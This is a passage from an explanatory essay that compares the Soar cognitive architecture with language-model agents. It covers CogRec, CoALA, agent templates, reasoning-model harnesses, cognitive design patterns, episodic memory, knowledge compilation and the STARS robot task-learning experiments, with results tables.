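Fan and Lan checked 42 recent systems for the whole sequence, in which a specific kind of failure opens a protected workspace, the workspace returns a result, and the agent compiles the result into a reusable rule with the right conditions. They found parts of the sequence in different systems, but no system combined them all. PALADIN matches types of tool error to recovery actions, Shepherd lets an agent branch off and undo its steps, and Reflexion changes later behaviour after a failure. Fan and Lan's ratings are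 provisional and come from a single coder, and their sample doesn't include CogRec, which comes close to the whole sequence.

### CogRec: asking a model at an impasse

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which recommends films and local businesses, restores impasses and chunking by making Soar the core of the agent and using the language model to advise it. Before the agent starts, DeepSeek-V3 writes about 500 if-then rules from some ten prompt templates for each dataset. Soar then uses those rules to make recommendations as long as they settle the choice.

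When Soar's rules don't settle a choice, a converter turns the contents of its working memory into a prompt for a language model. In one example, the user likes science fiction and the candidates are *Dune* and *The Godfather*. One rule favours *Dune* for its genre and another favours *The Godfather* for its rating. The prompt contains the user's history, the candidates, the reason for the tie, and an instruction to choose one and number the reasons. A second converter turns the model's reasons into conditions and its choice into an action, and Soar stores the result as a rule.

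The table gives the percentage of tests in which the item the user actually went on to choose was among the top ten recommendations:

| System | MovieLens-1M | Amazon movies | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogRec | 31.2 | 34.0 | 22.5 |
| GPT4Rec, a recommender built on a language model | 29.6 | 32.6 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 29.0 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| Soar alone | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

CogRec came first throughout, by modest margins over the other systems that use a language model. Its large lead over Soar alone is less informative, because the Soar baseline had only about 20 hand-written rules and no learning. Hu and colleagues ran a more useful test by switching chunking off. Accuracy fell nearly to that of DeepSeek-V3 alone, and the agent kept consulting the model at a high rate. With chunking on, the calls became steadily rarer and then levelled off, so the stored rules were evidently replacing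 many of the queries.

The rules CogRec stores are nevertheless weaker than ordinary Soar chunks. Soar normally finds a rule's conditions by tracing which facts the result depended on. In CogRec, the conditions come from the model's written reasons, which may not be what led to its choice. For any rule that began as a model's answer, this casts doubt on Hu and colleagues' claim that the resulting explanations are more trustworthy than ones generated afterwards.

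Their sample rule can also leave a tie unresolved. It came from a tie between films, and it proposes any candidate whose genre the user likes. If the user likes cyberpunk and two cyberpunk films are on the list, it proposes both. In Soar, the operators in a tie have already been proposed, so the agent normally learns a rule for preferring one to another. Hu and colleagues present the sample rule in simplified form, so the working version may be better.

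CogRec was also tested only on recommendation datasets, where a wrong rule merely produces a poor suggestion. *NL2GenSym* (2025) had already combined Soar with language models, using the models to generate Soar rules, with the water-jug puzzle as a case study.

### Templates in place of one architecture

Griffiths, who co-wrote CoALA, has since co-written a criticism of it. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* that CoALA organised existing work well but left open how to build language agents. They say developers still rely mostly on intuition and manual trial. The retail assistant supports their criticism, since its design stops roughly where a programmer would have to start making choices.

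An alternative is the agent template, a diagram of the model calls and tools an agent uses and how outputs pass between them. Each template is based on a specific psychological model or a known algorithm. Tree of Thoughts, for example, uses a classic search algorithm, with one module that generates steps and another that evaluates them. The Modular Agentic Planner has six modules inspired by the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning, and does well on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

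A template by Arumugam and Griffiths is much more specific than CoALA. It adapts posterior sampling, a method for exploring an unfamiliar environment. The agent keeps a written summary of what has been learned about the environment and what is still uncertain. One model call uses the summary to generate a complete description of the environment that is consistent with it. A second call chooses actions as if that description were true. After the episode, a third call updates the summary with the results. The agent explores because it acts on a different plausible description each time. In tests on the word game Wordle, the template kept the original algorithm's efficient exploration.

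Liu and colleagues argue against looking for a single best design, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no one strategy is best for every possible task. They also argue that known templates would still be good starting points if language models searched for designs themselves.

Liu and colleagues' proposal moves further from Soar than CoALA did. Soar is meant to be one architecture for every task, and Laird describes how different knowledge produces different search methods in it without changing the architecture. Liu and colleagues would have the designer choose a new architecture for each kind of problem. Their diagrams also contain no loops, so anything the agent must remember from one round to the next must be passed in and out as text. A template could implement CoALA's planning stage, but it wouldn't replace the memory and outer loop around it.

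### When the model does the planning

Sumers and colleagues suggested that better models might perform some of the framework's functions themselves. They imagined a future "GPT-N" that would list the possible actions, simulate and evaluate each one, and keep its whole memory in a very long context, but they thought this unlikely in the immediate future.

Reasoning models can now do much of the planning in CoALA's decision cycle. These language models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, this training teaches models to search, to prefer better chains of reasoning, and to check their work. Liu and colleagues treat a reasoning model as a template with a single module, and report that such models can often break a task into parts and solve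 them without a separate program to direct them.

The loop in current products is accordingly simple. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the one in OpenAI's programming agent. The program assembles a prompt and queries the model. If the model requests a tool, such as a command that edits a file, the program runs it and queries the model again with the result. This can happen many times before the model writes a closing message and the program returns control to the user. In CoALA's terms, this is ReAct's loop. If the model compares alternatives, it does so before the program receives any output.

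The outer program still has several things to do. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), another survey, lists enforcing safety rules, preserving state and controlling which tools the agent may use. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) adds managing what goes into the limited context and reusing earlier computation to save money. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls this surrounding software a harness and advises developers to keep asking what they can remove from it as models improve. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the end of its context, so engineers made the harness clear the context periodically. They had to reconsider that fix for the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5.

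External planning still helps in some cases. *DCAS* (2026) reports that explicit plans from stronger models helped a coding model work in harnesses it had not trained on. Liu and colleagues also cite CodeAdapt, in which ordinary models that could write and run code over several turns beat their reasoning-trained counterparts on a range of tasks while using fewer tokens.

Moving the evaluation inside the model also makes it harder to inspect. A Soar programmer can list the rejected operators and the preferences that eliminated them, and Tree of Thoughts records a score for every branch. The outer loop of a reasoning model typically receives one requested action, which it can check against a list of permissions but can't compare with the alternatives the model rejected.

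## What Laird and his colleagues say about language agents

Laird has written about language agents mostly with Robert Wray and James Kirk, his colleagues at the Center for Integrated Cognition in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) compare these agents with Soar and other older architectures, mechanism by mechanism. They place CoALA among "high-level proposals to draw lessons from cognitive architecture" and offer a more detailed comparison, but do not assess CoALA's design.

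Laird doesn't appear to have commented on CoALA by himself, so the opinions on record are ones he shares with his co-authors. His solo introduction to Soar came out a year before CoALA, and the descriptions of his podcast interviews don't mention it. Those interviews are *AI Agents to Model Human Cognition with John Laird*, which the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell hosted in May 2026, and two episodes of *AI and You*, one of which covers how language models reason.

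### Patterns that recur

Researchers from many intellectual traditions have proposed more than a hundred cognitive architectures. Wray and colleagues observe that these architectures have nevertheless come to share many parts. They call each recurring process or type of memory a cognitive design pattern. The term comes from software engineering, where a design pattern is a reusable outline of a solution that leaves the code to the programmer.

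Their examples come from Soar, ACT-R and the BDI family of architectures, in which an agent explicitly represents its beliefs, desires and intentions. In one pattern, three-stage commitment, the agent generates candidates, commits to one, and later reconsiders whether to keep it, demote it to a candidate again or drop it. A BDI agent does this with plans and a Soar agent with operators, but their algorithms have so little in common that comparing the algorithms alone would miss that they do the same job. Soar withdraws some facts automatically when the reasons for them no longer hold, whereas a BDI agent may calculate whether changing its plan is worthwhile.

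Wray and colleagues then look for the patterns in language agents. The table includes two systems that give language models a long-term memory, A-MEM and MemoryBank:

| Pattern | In Soar | Examples among language agents |
|---|---|---|
| Observe, decide, act | Proposing, selecting and applying operators | ReAct, Reflexion |
| Hierarchical decomposition | Substates for large operators | Voyager, Tree of Thoughts |
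| Memory for facts | Semantic memory | A-MEM, MemoryBank |
| Memory for past events | Episodic memory | Generative Agents, MemoryBank |
| Knowledge compilation | Chunking | Voyager, Reflexion |
| Three-stage commitment | Proposing, selecting and retracting operators | None listed |

The list is deliberately generous, and an agent can appear on it with only part of a pattern.

If separate groups kept arriving at the same patterns, a design's resemblance to Soar is weak evidence that Soar influenced it. A designer who needs an agent to act in a changing world may build a loop of observing, deciding and acting without having read about anyone else's. The evidence is stronger for CoALA, because Sumers and colleagues name Soar as their source.

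The convergence is easy to overstate, though. Wray and colleagues write only that groups found the patterns "somewhat independently". ACT-R and Soar both use production rules, so a pattern they share is less surprising than one either shares with BDI. The catalogue also comes from people who have worked on Soar for decades and are likely to notice the patterns Soar has.

Fan and Lan reach a similar conclusion by grading each correspondence separately. Their grades are documented descent, matching structure, comparable function achieved by different means, and mere resemblance. For example, they class PALADIN's recovery from tool errors as comparable in function to Soar's handling of impasses but internally different. Overall, they find that language agents often acquired adaptive memory, failure recovery and similar mechanisms through independent convergence.

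For somebody building an agent, the fact that several traditions converged on a mechanism may be a better reason to adopt it than its descent from an earlier architecture. If several traditions needed a way to reconsider commitments, a language agent probably will too. Wray and colleagues use the catalogue to find patterns that language agents lack and predict that adding them would help, but they report no experiments.

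### Making and dropping commitments

ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and single actions, covers most of the observe-decide-act pattern, but Wray and colleagues find that it lacks an explicit commitment step. For example, a ReAct agent might write that it will compare the prices of two flights and then book the cheaper one. Because this plan is only a sentence in the prompt, the model may book a flight after seeing the first price, and the program would not detect that the agent had abandoned its plan. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent would typically keep the comparison as an intention until it had finished, found it impossible or no longer had a reason to do it.

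Wray and colleagues ask, as a question for experiment, whether a commitment step would improve ReAct's reasoning. They cite research that questions how much of ReAct's success comes from breaking a problem into steps and how much from the examples in its prompts. If the success comes mostly from the examples, another step might only add computation.

An agent that makes commitments also needs a way to drop them. Wray and colleagues think language agents underuse reconsideration, and that it would help because chat models tend to resist major changes of direction. Some systems get part of the effect by deleting old text from the prompt. Reasoning models weaken the argument somewhat, since they are trained to check and revise their own steps. But a model can revise a step even when the program has no record of which goal the agent is pursuing or why it might give that goal up.

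Some agents now have parts of the pattern. Fan and Lan describe Devil's Advocate, which reflects on its plan before and after acting and can backtrack, and the Cognitive Control Architecture, which represents the agent's intentions as a graph and calls on an adjudicator when the agent deviates from it. They also cite studies of agents that drift away from their goal and of agents that settle too early on a course that is consistent but wrong. A commitment step could reduce drift but make early settling worse, so an experiment would have to measure both. As of July 2026, Fan and Lan present the full cycle, from commitment through reconsideration to a change of method, as a hypothesis to test.

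### Does Generative Agents have an episodic memory?

Park and colleagues don't call their agents' memory stream an episodic memory, but other researchers often do. Laird, Wray and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, were among them. Two years later, Wray and colleagues checked it against nine requirements adapted from earlier work by Nuxoll and Laird, and found that it fully met three. These are the main ones:

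| Requirement | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memories are about the agent itself | Yes | The text is in the third person, but agents treat it as their own past |
| Storage is automatic | Partly | A periodic process evaluates memories and saves some |
| Experience divides into distinct episodes | No | The divisions follow fixed periods |
| Retrieval can happen spontaneously | Yes | It runs automatically and repeatedly |
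| The agent can search its past deliberately | No | It can't construct a cue |
| Cues match the context stored with the memory | Partly | Retrieval relies on similarity of meaning |

Psychologists use the term "encoding specificity" for the match between a cue and the context stored with a memory. A person who enters a former home may remember living there because the floor plan matches the one stored with the memory. Generative Agents stores some context, such as the objects present, but searches by meaning. Suppose Klaus once argued about politics with a friend in a café, and the memory stream records only the argument and its subject. Sitting down with the same friend at the same table might not remind him of the argument. A Soar snapshot would include the friend and the table if they were in working memory at the time, and either could serve as a cue.

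As an example of a fixed period, Wray and colleagues mistakenly say that every 100 observations trigger a reflection. The trigger is actually the total importance of recent events, and 100 is only the number of memories the model then reads. The trigger therefore responds to what has happened, although it doesn't identify where one event ends and another begins.

Soar wouldn't meet every requirement either. It takes a snapshot after each decision, whether or not an event has ended, and the agent has to construct a cue to retrieve one. Laird and colleagues list spontaneous retrieval among the abilities that existing architectures mostly lack. Generative Agents, by contrast, does retrieve memories spontaneously, and Wray and colleagues suggest testing how its characters would behave if they could also search their memories on purpose.

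### Saving the results of reasoning

The other pattern Wray and colleagues consider underused is knowledge compilation, such as Soar's chunking. It could reduce the computation language agents need for reasoning. ReAct at least doubles the number of model calls by separating reasoning from action, and reasoning models need much more computation per answer than chat models.

Existing agents do some of this. Voyager saves working programs. Reflexion saves lessons from its failures, but they help almost only with further attempts at the same task. Wray and colleagues consider ExpeL the closest match because it draws general insights in plain language from its attempts at a set of problems. However, it does so in a separate training stage, whereas Soar learns while it works.

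Saving too much can cost more than it gains. Suppose that reasoning through a decision costs R, that checking the memory costs L every time, and that the memory holds a usable answer in a fraction p of cases. The average cost with the memory is L + (1 − p)R, which is less than R only if

pR > L

If reasoning takes 10,000 tokens and checking memory takes 500, checking saves tokens overall only if memory supplies the answer more than 5 percent of the time. As memory fills with lessons that rarely apply, checking takes more tokens, but the chance of finding the answer hardly changes. Researchers had found this "utility problem" in rule-learning systems by 1990, and it strongly influenced how Soar and similar architectures learn. Wray and colleagues expect language agents to encounter it too.

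Developers have since built more elaborate versions of knowledge compilation. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) proposes drawing lessons from efficient successes, wasteful successes, recoveries and failures. Each lesson links to the run that produced it, so developers can trace bad advice to its source. Fan and Lan describe SkVM, which recompiles an agent's skills when failures accumulate, restores an earlier version if a new one does worse, and turns reliable skills into code. GraSP, another system in their review, gives each skill conditions to check before and after use, and returns to general planning if repairs fail. Those conditions make a stored skill more like a Soar rule than Voyager's descriptions do.

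In *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling*, Moon, Rosé and Stamper (2026) propose compiling a strong language model's problem-solving knowledge into a separate, explicit agent. They are interested in education, where teachers want to inspect and edit what a system assumes a student knows. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), the knowledge behind a success often stays tied to the agent and situation that produced it, so another agent may have to rediscover it with considerable effort.

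CogRec, the Soar-based recommender, comes closest to testing Wray and colleagues' prediction, since chunking reduced its calls to the language model, but the prediction concerns agents built mainly from language models. Wray and his colleagues may be working on such agents themselves. At the 45th Soar Workshop (2025), Wray gave a talk on "Soar-inspired" hierarchical decomposition and knowledge compilation for language agents. If other developers adopt the results, Soar will have influenced their designs in the ordinary sense.

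### A pattern that may be new

Wray and colleagues also ask whether language models have given rise to patterns of their own. Their candidate is step-wise reflection, in which the system prompts the model to evaluate each response before going on. Frequent checks are useful because any response may be wrong, but the evaluation may be wrong too, and in the worst case the system could go on evaluating evaluations forever. The model also has no outside feedback in step-wise reflection, whereas an agent like Reflexion looks back over many steps, including what happened in its environment.

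Their more sophisticated example, self-consistency, fits this description poorly because it is a form of majority voting. A program can count the answers without using the model to judge anything, so the check can't fail in the way they describe, although the majority can still be wrong.

### Soar in charge, with a language model to consult

In their own systems, Laird and his colleagues usually keep Soar in control and use the language model as a source of knowledge. They started doing this before CoALA appeared. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a Soar agent they built for a simulated office robot. The agent combined answers from a language model with human instruction, planning and interaction with its surroundings. *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* (Kirk,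 Wray and Laird, 2024) describes the language model as an external knowledge source.

The 2022 agent needed a lot of human correction because many of the model's answers were useless to a robot. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (2024), Kirk, Wray and colleagues had the agent check the answers itself. They cite CoALA for its similar use of a language model as one component of a larger system.

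Their method, STARS, gets a robot's goals from language models. To tidy a kitchen, the robot needs a goal for each object, such as that the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed. The original agent asked a person for each goal. With STARS, the agent prompts GPT-3 and collects several of its most probable answers. It then simulates using each answer to check that it can parse the sentence, see every object mentioned and move the ones it needs to. If an answer fails, the agent sends it back with the reason, for instance that it can't see a cabinet, and collects new answers. GPT-4 picks the most reasonable of the answers that pass. The agent then plans its own actions to reach the goal, and the architecture's procedural learning stores the result.

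Kirk and colleagues compared STARS with basic prompting, in which the agent uses GPT-3's most probable answer unchecked. They also let a person approve or correct the goals, which brought both methods to 100 percent, and counted the words the person needed:

| Task | Objects | Goals achieved, basic prompting | Goals achieved, STARS | Person's words, basic prompting | Person's words, STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
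| Tidy kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organise office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

Over 70 percent of the answers GPT-3 gave for the kitchen, and 85 percent of those for the office, were ones the robot couldn't have acted on. Collecting more answers without checking them didn't help, and in the office it made the results worse. In the kitchen, the entire gain came from checking and repair. Letting GPT-4 choose added nothing there, because the agent couldn't tell clean dishes from dirty ones. When Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few assumptions, for example that dishes on the table are dirty, the kitchen score rose to 92.5 percent.

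They ran STARS ten times on each task and the results varied little, but they report the other conditions from single runs. The percentages are also for GPT-3, a text-only model much weaker than current ones, so repeating the experiment with a current model would probably produce fewer unusable answers.

Learning the kitchen tasks with STARS took about 140,000 tokens, over three times as many as basic prompting. After learning with a person's approval, the agent did each task perfectly the second time from a two-word command, without calling the language model. Wray and colleagues expect knowledge compilation to reduce language model use in the same way.

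*Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* uses the language model earlier, before problem solving begins. Given an ordinary-language description of a type of problem, the model writes a semi-formal specification, guided by prompts based on AI research and on George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*. A cognitive system such as Soar then solves individual problems of that type with general methods such as search. For the water-jug puzzle, a person would no longer have to work out how to represent the jugs. The need for such work was one of the old complaints about cognitive systems. A CoALA agent would typically consult its model at each decision, whereas here the model is used to define the problem. Wray and colleagues called the result preliminary. Soar's *Publications* page lists a 2025 journal paper on the same subject.

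In 2023, Laird and colleagues proposed putting a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, inside Soar as an additional long-term memory. The transformer would learn from the agent's own experience to predict how perception, reasoning and retrieval would next change working memory. Soar would place these predictions in a separate buffer, where rules could use them to detect unusual events or anticipate the effect of an action.

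CoALA's working memory consists mostly of text, but Laird and colleagues want to keep Soar's graphs and treat language as one kind of content among several. They leave open whether language alone would be enough for an agent's reasoning. CoALA counts an existing language model's weights as procedural memory, whereas Laird and colleagues consider such a model similar enough to semantic memory that the model might replace it. They would keep episodic memory in any case. An agent could use a transformer to predict what sort of promise it would usually make, but it needs a record of what it actually promised.

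Their proposal faces several obstacles. Transformers normally process sequences, while Soar's working memory is a graph in which many things change at once. Training on each new experience might erase older knowledge, and one agent's experience might be too little to learn from. As a fallback, they suggest a robot that works for eight hours a day and replays its episodic memories while inactive to train the transformer, much as people may consolidate memories during sleep.
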